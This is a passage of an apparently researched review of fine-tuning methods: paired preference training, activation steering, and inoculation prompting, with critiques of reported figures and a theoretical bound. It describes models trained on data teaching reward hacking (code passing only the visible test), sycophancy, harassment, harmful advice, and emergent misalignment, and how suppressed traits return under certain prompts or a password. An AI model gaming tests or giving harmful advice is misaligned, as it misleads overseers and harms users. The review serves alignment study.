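plus terms of order η³ and smaller. H₋ is the Hessian of the p₋ loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how g₋ changes as the weights move. The η² term arises because the first step has already moved the weights by the time the model computes g₋. PFT computes both gradients at the same weights and adds them, so this term disappears.

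A toy model with a single weight θ shows the effect. Let the p₊ loss be ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and the p₋ loss be ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. Starting from θ = 0 with η = 0.1, a simultaneous update leaves θ at 0. An alternating update that applies p₊ first moves θ to 0.1 and then to −0.01, slightly towards the minimum of the loss applied second. Reversing the order gives +0.01.

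Wang and colleagues describe the extra term as second-order interference, but it may not be harmful. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analysed the same kind of term for successive batches from a single task. If the two orders are equally common, the average of the extra term is

½ η²λ₊λ₋ ∇(g₊·g₋)

which moves the weights towards a larger inner product between the two gradients. When the inner product is positive, a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other. Applied to opposed preferences, this suggests that alternating in random order would steer training towards weights where learning one answer does less damage to the other. Only a fixed order gives one side the consistent advantage seen in the toy model.

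In practice, PFT and ordinary SFT are also closer than the derivation implies. In Wang and colleagues' listed settings, each SFT update averages the gradients of 16 examples. If the developer shuffles a two-sided dataset, usually about eight of the 16 examples will come from each side. PFT also updates sequentially, so similar η² terms link successive batches of pairs.

### Training on one side

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open chat models, Qwen2.5 (3 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They used about 1,000 examples and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Some runs used examples from only one side of each pair.

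Before training, Qwen-3B scored 48.30% on the pick-one test under p₊ and 63.51% under p₋. SFT on the p₊ side alone raised the p₊ score to 85.29% but lowered the p₋ score to 35.32%. If the model always picked one of the options, it chose the p₊ side about 65% of the time when the prompt asked for p₋, up from 36%. That increase was about three quarters as large as the increase when the prompt asked for p₊. SFT on the p₋ side had the opposite effect, with scores of 33.68% under p₊ and 85.61% under p₋.

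Llama behaved differently, improving on both sides after SFT on the p₊ side alone. Its p₊ score rose from 48.27% to 94.15%, and its p₋ score rose from 55.48% to 64.37%. One-sided data doesn't reward a model for reading the condition, so the p₋ gain needs another explanation. Before SFT, Llama averaged 51.88% across the two sides, barely above the 50% that a model would score by ignoring the condition. It may have struggled with the question format, in which case examples from either side could have helped it use an ability it already had.

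### Two-sided data and the paired loss

The second test set is the Behavioral Question Datasets (BQD). Wang and colleagues kept three of its seven behaviours: hallucination, myopic reward and sycophancy. They credit the set to *SteerLM*, but the seven behaviours match those in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which tested each with 50 held-out questions.

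Of these behaviors, only myopic reward, preferring a benefit now to a larger one later, is clearly a value conflict like those in VCD. One side of the hallucination pair is simply false, since by definition the model must assume that things are true "even if they are not". Sycophancy is less clear-cut. Panickssery and colleagues took its questions from datasets about politics and language-processing research, where agreeing with the user is not necessarily false. But the definition of the opposite side includes being "always truthful", and few people would want an assistant that gave up truthfulness on request.

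The table shows the average of the p₊ and p₋ scores on the pick-one test, in per cent. "Both" means the training data contained both sides. DPO on both sides is essentially Gallego's method applied to these questions.

| Test and model | Untrained | SFT, p₊ only | SFT, p₋ only | SFT, both | DPO, both | PFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD, Qwen-3B | 55.91 | 60.30 | 59.65 | 79.63 | 75.85 | 85.07 |
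| VCD, Qwen-7B | 66.00 | 64.54 | 57.41 | 59.82 | 73.32 | 74.96 |
| VCD, Llama-8B | 51.88 | 79.26 | 77.45 | 86.62 | 87.01 | 88.88 |
| BQD, Qwen-3B | 60.00 | 38.67 | 42.33 | 52.00 | 63.00 | 69.67 |
| BQD, Qwen-7B | 63.67 | 50.67 | 55.67 | 68.00 | 71.00 | 77.33 |
| BQD, Llama-8B | 71.33 | 65.67 | 71.33 | 96.67 | 94.00 | 96.67 |

PFT differs from one-sided training in both its data and its training procedure. Ordinary SFT on both sides of the data lets us measure the two effects separately. For Qwen-3B on VCD, adding the other side of the data raised the average by 19 points over the better one-sided run, and switching to PFT added about 5 more. For Llama, the gains were 7 and 2 points. Most of the improvement on these two models therefore came from the two-sided data, which any developer could use with standard SFT software.

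Qwen-7B is the exception. Ordinary SFT on both sides lowered its score from 66.00% before training to 59.82%, while PFT raised it to 74.96%. A 15-point gap is surprising for two methods that minimise the same total on the same data. DPO on both sides reached 73.32%, so the data can't have caused the low SFT score. Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, and the SFT run may have gone badly.

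On the behavioural questions, Llama scores 98.67% under p₊ and 94.67% under p₋ with both ordinary SFT and PFT. The SFT, DPO and PFT scores on this test are all whole multiples of 1/150, which fits a test of 150 questions, 50 for each behaviour. If so, each version of Llama got 290 out of 300 answers right. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives PFT's best accuracy as 96.67%, which is the average of Llama's two scores and is matched by ordinary SFT.

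PFT compares more favourably with a pair of one-sided SFT models, where a developer could send each request to the model that matches the user's preference. On VCD, such a pair would average 85.45% for Qwen-3B, 75.40% for Qwen-7B and 91.20% for Llama. PFT comes within half a point of this on both Qwen models and within 2.3 points on Llama. So when the prompt states the preference, training one model to hold both dispositions reduces accuracy very little.

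PFT's lead over ordinary SFT is larger on the select-all test. Qwen-3B averaged 11.64% before training, 20.16% after SFT on both sides and 44.76% after PFT. Two-sided SFT did worse than SFT on the p₋ side alone, which reached 28.02%. PFT also led two-sided SFT by 6 to 7 points on each of the other two models.

The loss function may not explain these leads. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare training data containing chains of thought (written-out reasoning that leads to the answer) from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. With ChatGPT's reasoning, the three models scored 0.44, 0.53 and 0.62 on select-all, almost exactly the PFT results in the main experiment. It is unclear whether the SFT baseline also had reasoning to learn from. If it didn't, the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the reasoning, which could plausibly help a model sort every option correctly. The paper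 also doesn't make clear whether 1,000 examples means 1,000 answers or 1,000 pairs. If it means pairs, PFT had twice as many answers to learn from.

Some of the printed averages are wrong. Two-sided DPO on Qwen-3B scored 41.13% and 39.62% on select-all, but the table gives the average as 35.17% instead of 40.38%. With the correct average, PFT's lead over DPO on this test falls from 9.6 points to 4.4.

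### Steering without training

Wang and colleagues also compared PFT with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method for which Panickssery and colleagues assembled the behavioural questions. CAA changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The researchers make two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. At one chosen layer, they record the activations at each letter and subtract the second set from the first. They average this difference over many questions to get a *steering vector*, v.

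When the model answers a new question, Panickssery and colleagues add αv, a multiple of the behaviour's vector v, to its activations at every position after the prompt. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative one less. In Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the probability of short-sighted answers rose from 0.49 to 0.66 with α = 1 and fell to 0.44 with α = −1. Requesting short-sightedness in the system prompt raised it to 0.81, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.94. Sycophancy was harder to steer, and adding its vector lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. They kept the multipliers small because larger ones made the model's writing worse.

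Wang and colleagues report that CAA brought "minimal or negligible improvement", which is fair for Qwen-7B but not for Llama. Qwen-7B's pick-one average on VCD fell from 66.00% to 62.92% with the p₊ vector and to 61.48% with the p₋ vector. Llama's average rose from 51.88% to more than 76% with either vector, a large gain for a method with no training.

The averages also put steering at a disadvantage. Each vector pushes the model towards one side, but half of its average comes from prompts for the other side. An operator who can change the system prompt could change the sign of the vector too. If each vector is scored only on prompts for its own side, the averages become 68.5% for both Qwen models and 81.3% for Llama. PFT still leads by 17, 6 and 8 points, but steering improves on the untrained score for all three models.

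CAA is also weak when the prompt already specifies a disposition. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises it for ignoring how strongly the model already shows the behaviour in a given context. A steering vector that makes an undecided model bold might have little effect on a model that is already bold, or might make it too bold. PFT trains the model on answers with the preference in the prompt, so it doesn't need a separate multiplier for each case.

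### Weights, data and other abilities

Wang and colleagues varied the weights λ₊ and λ₋ between 0 and 1 with Qwen-3B. The model did poorly when either weight was zero, which turns PFT into one-sided training. Even a small weight greatly improved results on its side, and equal weights of 1 gave the best select-all results.

A small weight in the loss can be enough because the preference is part of the input, so the best answer under p₋ does not depend on how much p₊ counts. Any positive weights lead to the same optimum if the model is flexible enough and trains for long enough. A lower weight mainly slows learning for the preference it applies to.

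The gains from more data levelled off after about 1,000 examples. PFT kept its advantage over one-sided training until the number of examples fell to about 650.

A model trained on 1,000 examples from one value pair, such as the one on risk, did best on that pair but did not transfer well to the others. Training on all four pairs gave more even results, although accuracy on each pair could be slightly lower. A developer who wants a model to switch between competition and collaboration should probably include examples of that conflict in the training data.

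Wang and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, to check whether training damaged general abilities. After training on either dataset, both Qwen models stayed within 0.3 points of their untrained averages. Llama fell from 68.0% to 66.7% after training on VCD and to 66.8% after training on the behavioural questions. These changes are small, and Wang and colleagues do not consider them significant. However, they list Llama's scores for six separate pairs, and all six are below the untrained score. The largest drop, 2.2 points, followed training on the hallucination pair, where half of the examples teach the model to choose false answers.

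### Longer answers and user histories

The models trained on multiple-choice questions, but most users want advice in sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the models the same kind of scenario without options and had GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 10 how well each reply fitted the preference. On VCD, PFT raised the p₊ scores from 6.54 to 7.53 for Qwen-3B, from 6.08 to 7.18 for Qwen-7B and from 6.04 to 7.26 for Llama. The p₋ scores had little room to rise, starting between 8.27 and 8.59 and ending between 8.57 and 8.64. It seems that ordinary chat models already give cautious advice well and that PFT mainly improves their bold advice.

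These gains matter because a model that succeeds on multiple-choice questions may not behave the same way in free text. Panickssery and colleagues found that the effects of SFT on multiple-choice sycophancy questions did not carry over to open-ended ones. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* that models ranked values differently in multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

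The ratings are less reliable than the pick-one scores. Human annotators judged 83% of a sample of GPT's ratings reasonable. They also noticed that GPT gave slightly higher scores to fluent answers, even when they fitted the preference imperfectly, so a gain of one point could partly reflect smoother writing. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call 8.69 the highest open-ended score, but two-sided DPO reached 8.93 with the same model on the same questions.

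Users rarely say that they are risk-averse, so Wang and colleagues also propose inferring the preference from a user's past behavior. Their method puts three examples from the user's history into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The results they cite are in a chart that compares untrained, one-sided and two-sided models on each value. The chart does not compare the same model with and without the three examples, so their effect remains unclear.

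The abstract nevertheless claims "a 44.76% improvement in user-specific preference alignment" over single-preference models when user history is limited. The same number appears in the main results as Qwen-3B's absolute select-all accuracy after PFT. It doesn't match any improvement in that column, where PFT's gain over one-sided SFT was 22.9 points for the p₊ run and 16.7 for the p₋ run, or relative gains of 105% and 60%. Nothing else in the paper supports the claim. Wang, Lin and colleagues withdrew an earlier version, *Personalization Under Value Conflict*, from the ICLR 2026 conference. That version claimed an improvement of up to 20.05% in open-ended scores and did not mention 44.76%. They most likely mistook the accuracy for an improvement while revising the abstract.

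Wang and colleagues carried out only the first of the four tests of separation, which checks whether the model shows each disposition on request. They report no scores for prompts without a preference, so PFT could have shifted the default advice towards either side. For example, a customer who never mentions risk might receive bolder advice after this training, and readers could not detect the change from the reported scores. Wang and colleagues also do not test negated preferences or compare the activations behind the two kinds of answer.

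### The claim about sensitivity

Wang and colleagues support PFT with a mathematical bound on how badly a model can do on preferences it has not seen, such as moderate caution. They represent every preference as a vector, so that two preferences lie some distance apart, and assume that losses are between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound for every preference p is

R(p) ≤ maxᵢ R̂(pᵢ) + Lε + √(log(2M/δ) / 2n)

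R(p) is the model's expected loss under preference p, and R̂(pᵢ) is its average loss on n examples of pᵢ, the i-th of M training preferences. The radius ε is the largest distance from any preference to the nearest training preference. The model's sensitivity, L, is the most that the loss on a fixed scenario and answer can change per unit of distance between preferences. The last term allows for sampling error.

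According to Wang and colleagues, training on opposed pairs reduces both ε and L. The claim about ε is reasonable because, with training data at both ends of a line, every point on the line is within half the line's length of an end. But ordinary SFT on two-sided data covers the same two ends, so this is not an advantage of the paired loss.

The claim about L conflicts with the purpose of the method. The argument here follows from the definitions in the paper and does not come from a published critique. Take the answer "go" to the question about the start-up. A model that separates the two dispositions has to give "go" a low loss under p₊ and a high loss under p₋. By the definition of L,

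L ≥ |ℓ(x, p₊, go) − ℓ(x, p₋, go)| / ‖p₊ − p₋‖

Suppose the distance between the two preferences is 1. If an untrained model gives "go" a probability of 0.55 under p₊ and 0.45 under p₋, the difference in loss is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the difference becomes log 9, or about 2.2, and L must be at least that large. L can be zero only if the model has collapsed and ignores the preference altogether.

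The pick-one scores support the same conclusion. If they are treated as probabilities, which is only a rough approximation, the difference in loss for Qwen-3B rises from about 0.28 before training to 1.58 after PFT. Successful paired training should therefore raise the minimum value of L, but Wang and colleagues say it lowers L. They call the reduction empirical but report no measurement of it.

Training might also move the vectors for p₊ and p₋ further apart, which would let L stay low, but this would not help the bound because ε would grow with the distance. If the two ends are the only training preferences, the midpoint is half the distance from either, and Lε is at least half the difference in loss. That half is 1.1 in the example, while a model that chose between "stay" and "go" by tossing a coin would have a loss of 0.69. The bound therefore cannot guarantee that a well-separated model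 does better than a coin toss on a preference halfway between the two.

A weaker version of the claim might still be true. Paired training could make a model less sensitive to harmless differences in wording, such as "avoid risk" versus "put safety first", while making it more sensitive to the difference between caution and boldness. Researchers could test this by comparing how much the loss changes between paraphrases of one preference with how much it changes between opposite preferences.

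Another problem with the bound is that it compares the loss on the same answer under neighbouring preferences, while the correct answer changes from one end to the other. A model that trained only on p₊ and always says "go" has a training loss close to zero. L is also close to zero, because the preference doesn't affect the model's answers. If the bound applied, the expected loss under p₋ would also be small, apart from sampling error, but the model gives the wrong answer under p₋ every time.

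Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the proof needs an additional stability assumption if the data depend on the preference. They add that both sides of a pair share the same scenarios, which makes the data more alike. But the target answers are opposites by design. The right advice has to switch from "stay" to "go" somewhere between caution and boldness, and the labels in VCD don't show where because they only assign each option to one end or the other.

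## Inoculation prompting: training a trait so that it appears only under one prompt

Gallego's method and PFT both attach an explicit instruction to each disposition, and neither set of experiments measured what the model did without one. Inoculation prompting is mainly about shaping this default behaviour. It is for developers whose training data teaches something useful together with something unwanted, and who want the model to show only the useful part by default.

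Suppose the adviser who writes a bank's clearest letters about pensions always recommends the risky option. A model fine-tuned on those letters would learn to explain pensions well, but also to recommend the risky option. With inoculation prompting, the bank puts a line such as "You embrace risk" before every training example, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the line out when customers use the model. The bank hopes the model will still write clearly but recommend the risky option much less often.

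Two groups published the method in October 2025, both in papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the extra line in the system prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put it in the user's message, because in early trials this did less harm to the skills they wanted to keep.

### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two harmless traits. They had GPT-4o translate the worked solutions to school mathematics problems into Spanish, in all capital letters, and left the problems in English. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers with SFT in three separate runs. In one run they added nothing to the problems, and in the other two they put either "You always speak in Spanish" or "You always capitalize your responses" before every problem. They then tested each model on 100 general chat requests without an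 added line.

The model from the plain run showed both traits on the chat requests. The model trained with the line about Spanish almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. It had learned to write capitalised English, although none of its training answers were in English. The model trained with the line about capitals wrote Spanish with normal capitalisation.

The Spanish line also weakened the trait it did not mention, since GPT-4.1 used capitals less often than after plain training. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the effect of the Spanish line depended heavily on the test prompt. The model trained with that line wrote capitalised English 75% of the time under a neutral system prompt that asked for concise answers, but 35% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant" alone. Testing with only one neutral prompt could therefore have given a wrong idea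 of the model's default. The model trained with the capitals line wrote ordinary Spanish 96% and 100% of the time under the same two prompts.

A second example from the same paper is closer to the problem of the two advisers, because an answer can be in both Spanish and capitals but not in both Spanish and French. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When trained without any added line, GPT-4.1 answered new requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Putting a corresponding line before the French half only made it answer in Spanish. In effect, the absence of a prompt served as the second condition. This let the developer choose how the model behaves by default, which training with two explicit prompts leaves to chance.

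### Harmful data and flawed rewards

The more practical use is against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow data. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it. One contains insecure code, and another contains answers that exploit the stated scoring rule of a harmless task, known as *reward hacking*. The third, which they created, contains odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet it also made models broadly misaligned.

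To measure the effect, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions and had a judge model rate how well each answer fitted human values. Answers that scored below 50 out of 100 counted as misaligned. They discarded incoherent answers and averaged the results over three training runs.

Training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed almost all of the misalignment from GPT-4.1 on all three datasets, and greatly reduced it in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. When prompted without the line, the GPT-4.1 models still wrote insecure code, exploited scoring rules and expressed odd tastes. Because the line described malice rather than these narrow habits, the habits became part of the models' default behavior. This suited the experiment, which aimed to keep the habits, but it would not have helped a developer who wanted secure code.

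Wichers and colleagues tried four cases in which training data teaches a model a bad habit along with a skill because of a poor reward or a biased sample.

| Training task | Model | Unwanted habit | What the added line asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Qwen2-7B, before chat training | Returning a fixed value that passes the one visible test | Code that works only on the visible test |
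| Scoring restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | Llama-3-8B | Giving high scores to any review that mentions ambiance | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance |
| Finding common divisors | Gemma-2B | Agreeing with a user's wrong solution | Treating the user's solution as correct |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Qwen2-7B, before chat training | Harassing language | A mean or harassing reply |

Every training solution in the coding experiment cheated, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. A solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. The researchers think the model learned Python syntax and instruction-following from the cheating solutions without adopting the cheating. All four prompts did better than the baseline of training normally and adding an instruction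 such as "Write a general solution to the problem" when testing.

In the review test data, mentions of ambiance went with low scores. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased training data. On the Reddit task, four of five prompts reduced harassment relative to the baseline.

Small changes in wording could have a large effect. On the divisor problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that for insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

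### Two explanations

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising in the training answers. In SFT, the push on the log-odds of an answer is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model would answer a mathematics problem in Spanish 1% of the time, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If the line "You always speak in Spanish" raises that probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, so training does little to make Spanish a general habit. The model still has to learn the capitals, because the line does not make them more likely.

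This explanation implies that the line has to describe the trait, and several results support that. For the insecure-code data, Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that was close to a working line but left out the sentence about subtle errors, and it did not reduce misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse than lines that asked for the bad habit. They also measured how strongly each candidate line produced the habit before training, and compared this with the line's later success. The correlation was 0.57 for both a second coding model and the divisor problems, 0.69 for Reddit replies and 0.90 for reviews. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

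Two cases fit less well. None of the coding lines made the untrained Qwen2 model cheat, though some worked very well in training. They may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in samples. The other case involves *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. The fine-tuned model then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A line about hating owls prevented the change, while one about loving birds did not. Here the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the line's meaning.

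The other explanation is *conditionalisation*. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) defines a trait as conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the trait much more strongly with that pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it. The pattern can be any text that stayed the same throughout training, whatever it means. On this account, a model trained with a fixed line learns to write capitalised Spanish when the line is present, and both traits weaken when it is absent. Some of the apparent success of inoculation would then come from testing under a different prompt.

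A toy model, which neither group proposed, shows how the two effects can combine. Let a be the log-odds of the trait with no prompt, and let b be the amount the training prompt adds. Every training example includes the prompt, so the loss depends only on a + b, and gradient descent raises a and b equally. If the developer uses thousands of different wordings, each wording has its own b, which receives few updates, so nearly all of the change goes into a. Suppose the trait has a 1% probability with no prompt before training, and training continues until it reaches 99% under the training prompt.

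| Training prompt | Trait under that prompt before training | Default after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| Fixed, unrelated to the trait | 1% | 50% |
| Fixed, requests the trait | 95% | 2% |
| Many wordings, all request the trait | 95% | 5% |
| Fixed, requests the trait weakly | 50% | 9% |
| Many wordings, all request it weakly | 50% | 50% |

The second row shows conditionalisation on its own. It also applies to the capitals when the prompt asks only for Spanish, so it predicts that a fixed prompt will weaken the wanted trait. The last four rows suggest that varying the wording should do little harm if the request works well on the untrained model, but a lot if it works poorly. The percentages are only illustrative, because real networks share far more than one number between prompts.

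Tan and colleagues came close to separating the explanations in an experiment with two invented characters. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the fixed prompt, and the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made the model answer in German as Bob too. The prompt therefore limited German to Alice only after the model had learned to associate it with German, so a constant string was not enough. But the first stage also taught the model that a change of name means a change of language, which could explain part of the difference.

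The result was also less consistent with other traits. After a first stage that associated Alice with capitals and Bob with Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was clearly weaker than a request for capitals.

### Irrelevant prompts and changing words

Riché and Warncke tested conditionalisation more directly by repeating experiments from both papers with two further kinds of training prompt. One was a fixed line unrelated to either trait, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" or a sentence introducing a perfume designer in New York. If inoculation works only because the prompt requests the trait, such a line should have no effect. The other was a set of rephrasings of the inoculation line, usually several thousand, that kept the request but varied the wording. If inoculation depends on the fixed wording, training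 with the rephrasings should bring the traits back.

The table gives their findings for five of the seven setups. In the last three, the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour in the data, such as giving bad medical advice, and the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment.

| Wanted and unwanted traits | Irrelevant fixed line | Fixed inoculation line | Rephrased inoculation lines |
|---|---|---|---|
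| French or poetic; playful or sceptical | Suppressed some traits partly or fully | Suppressed both | Most of the wanted trait returned, the unwanted one rose slightly |
| Spanish and capitals, each wanted in turn | Strengthened both | Suppressed both | The wanted trait recovered, but the unwanted one rose too |
| Bad medical advice; misalignment | One line partly suppressed misalignment | Suppressed both | Most of the bad advice returned, misalignment fell only slightly |
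| Insecure code; misalignment | One line clearly reduced misalignment | One of two lines reduced misalignment | The reduction disappeared |
| Reward hacking; misalignment | Similar to insecure code | Both lines reduced misalignment | Most of the reduction disappeared |

The irrelevant lines sometimes suppressed traits, which the surprise explanation does not predict. In the first setup, the suppression grew with dataset size. But for Spanish and capitals, the same kind of line made both traits carry over better to new requests. Neither explanation predicts this, and Riché and Warncke call it surprising.

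The rephrasings are the more useful test for a developer, since anyone could generate them. In the first setup they restored the wanted trait with little return of the unwanted one, as in the fourth row of the toy model. In most of the other setups, the unwanted trait returned as well. For the insecure-code and reward-hacking data, much of what had looked like inoculation evidently depended on the fixed wording.

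Even switching from one neutral prompt to another between training and testing could have a large effect. In the insecure-code setup, Riché and Warncke trained one model with Qwen's standard system prompt and tested it with "You are a helpful assistant". It showed much less misalignment than a model trained and tested with the same prompt. Any comparison between an inoculated model and one trained without inoculation therefore needs a control whose prompt also changes between training and testing.

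Wichers and colleagues did include such a control and concluded that a change of prompt could not explain their coding results. The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, because the effect of irrelevant lines varied widely between setups. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but say they can't determine how much. Most of their results come from one training run each, on weaker models than GPT-4.1. In their insecure-code setup, the line that described general misalignment didn't work at all, although a similar line had worked for Tan and colleagues.

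One of their objections applies to the inoculation lines. "You give harmful medical advice" describes almost exactly what the medical dataset teaches, so a model that obeyed the line perfectly would have nothing left to learn from the data, wanted or unwanted. Finding no misalignment after training would then be weak evidence that inoculation can be selective.

### Different prompts for clean and mixed examples

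If a fixed line makes the wanted trait depend on that line, the developer could show the model some examples of the trait without the line. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into *stratified inoculation prompting*. The method assumes that a small part of the data is clean, meaning that it shows the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean (about 250 out of 5,000). The developer repeats the clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training run. Mixed examples, which show both traits, fill the rest.

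Every mixed example receives the inoculation line, such as "You give reckless financial advice". The clean examples receive system prompts from four groups in roughly equal shares:

- neutral prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or no system prompt
- unrelated statements, such as "Honey can remain edible for very long periods"
- requests for the opposite behaviour, such as "You provide careful, responsible financial guidance"
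- an instruction to reject the inoculation line, which it quotes in full

The third and fourth groups make this method similar to paired contrastive training. The model sees requests for recklessness with reckless answers and requests for care with careful ones, although the method doesn't require both answers to the same question. The neutral prompts and unrelated statements also cover the default and the boundary.

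Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared the method with ordinary inoculation in six setups, using five open models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Both methods had the same clean examples, but ordinary inoculation used each one once, with the inoculation line added. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs. They measured the wanted trait with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait over six kinds of prompt that do not ask for it. The last column shows leakage after training on a full-sized dataset of only clean examples.

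| Wanted / unwanted trait | Wanted, ordinary | Wanted, stratified | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French / capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
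| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Ordinary inoculation looks much weaker here than in the 2025 papers. On the financial data, the model still gave harmful advice most of the time, even with the helpful-assistant prompt, where it scored 76.7, compared with 89.9 for SFT without inoculation. The stratified method reduced leakage in all six setups, but in five of them leakage stayed above the level for clean data alone, though the difference for historical context was within the margin of error. On financial advice, leakage was seven times the clean-data level. The wanted trait suffered only in the financial setup, where the score for technical terms fell by 7.8 points. For self-introductions and historical context, the gain in the wanted trait was too small to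 distinguish from chance.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested how much the variety of prompts contributes by running a version without repetition and changing only the prompts on the clean examples. Replacing the inoculation line with "You are a helpful assistant" improved the average score for the wanted trait and reduced average leakage. Using the four groups of prompts instead reduced leakage further but made no clear difference to the wanted trait. So the wanted trait seems to need examples without the inoculation line, but not a wide range of prompts. For poetic style, however, the single neutral prompt led to more leakage than ordinary inoculation, and the varied prompts did better than the single one.

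Compared with ordinary inoculation, the method also reduced emergent misalignment in the three setups with harmful advice, from 28.5% to 12.6% for financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The financial figure needs some care because the rate counts only coherent answers, and nearly two thirds of that model's answers failed the coherence check or an earlier check for garbled text.

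A developer with 250 clean examples could also discard the mixed ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this by training on the clean examples alone, repeating them about twenty times to match the length of the other runs. On a scale where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is SFT on mixed data, average leakage was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the stratified method. The wanted trait was somewhat weaker, at 0.91 of its level after full clean training, compared with 0.97 for the stratified method. In the financial models, 287 of 600 answers were also too garbled to use. The mixed data are therefore worth keeping, but mostly because they improve the answers and strengthen the wanted trait, not because they help suppress the unwanted one.

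Leakage rose substantially when the researchers deliberately put mixed answers among the clean examples, but clean answers among the inoculated examples had little effect. If a developer is unsure about an example, it is therefore safer to add the inoculation line.

After inoculation prompting, the model can still show the unwanted trait on request, sometimes only when the request uses one particular wording. In the French setup, the model scored 90.6 for capitals under the inoculation line but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals. The researchers tried two ways to restrict access further. In one, they replaced some of the mixed answers under the inoculation line with clean answers. The trait then appeared under that line roughly in proportion to the mixed answers that remained, as expected from SFT on inconsistent answers to the same prompt.

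In the other, they added a clause to the inoculation line so that it applied only when a certain password was present, and they paired some of the clean examples with wrong passwords. The correct password produced far more of the trait than any of the twelve wrong or altered versions they tried. An operator could then remove the password from users' messages, but the researchers did not systematically search for other prompts that might produce the trait. Other groups have used a learned token instead of a written request.

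### Which prompts bring the trait back

A prompt can revive an inoculated trait without asking for it. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning, such as "You write secure code", can do this. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would do this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of bad advice, covering medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security. Every training example included the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

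They then tried 18 system prompts on each model and sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the line used in training. Prompts that asked for risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate, but by less.

For each test prompt t, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations at one layer, just before it began to answer. These activations form a vector h(q,t), which also depends on the user's question q. They compared it with μ, the average of the same vector over all the inoculated training examples. The similarity score for a prompt is

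s(t) = average over q of cos(h(q,t), μ)

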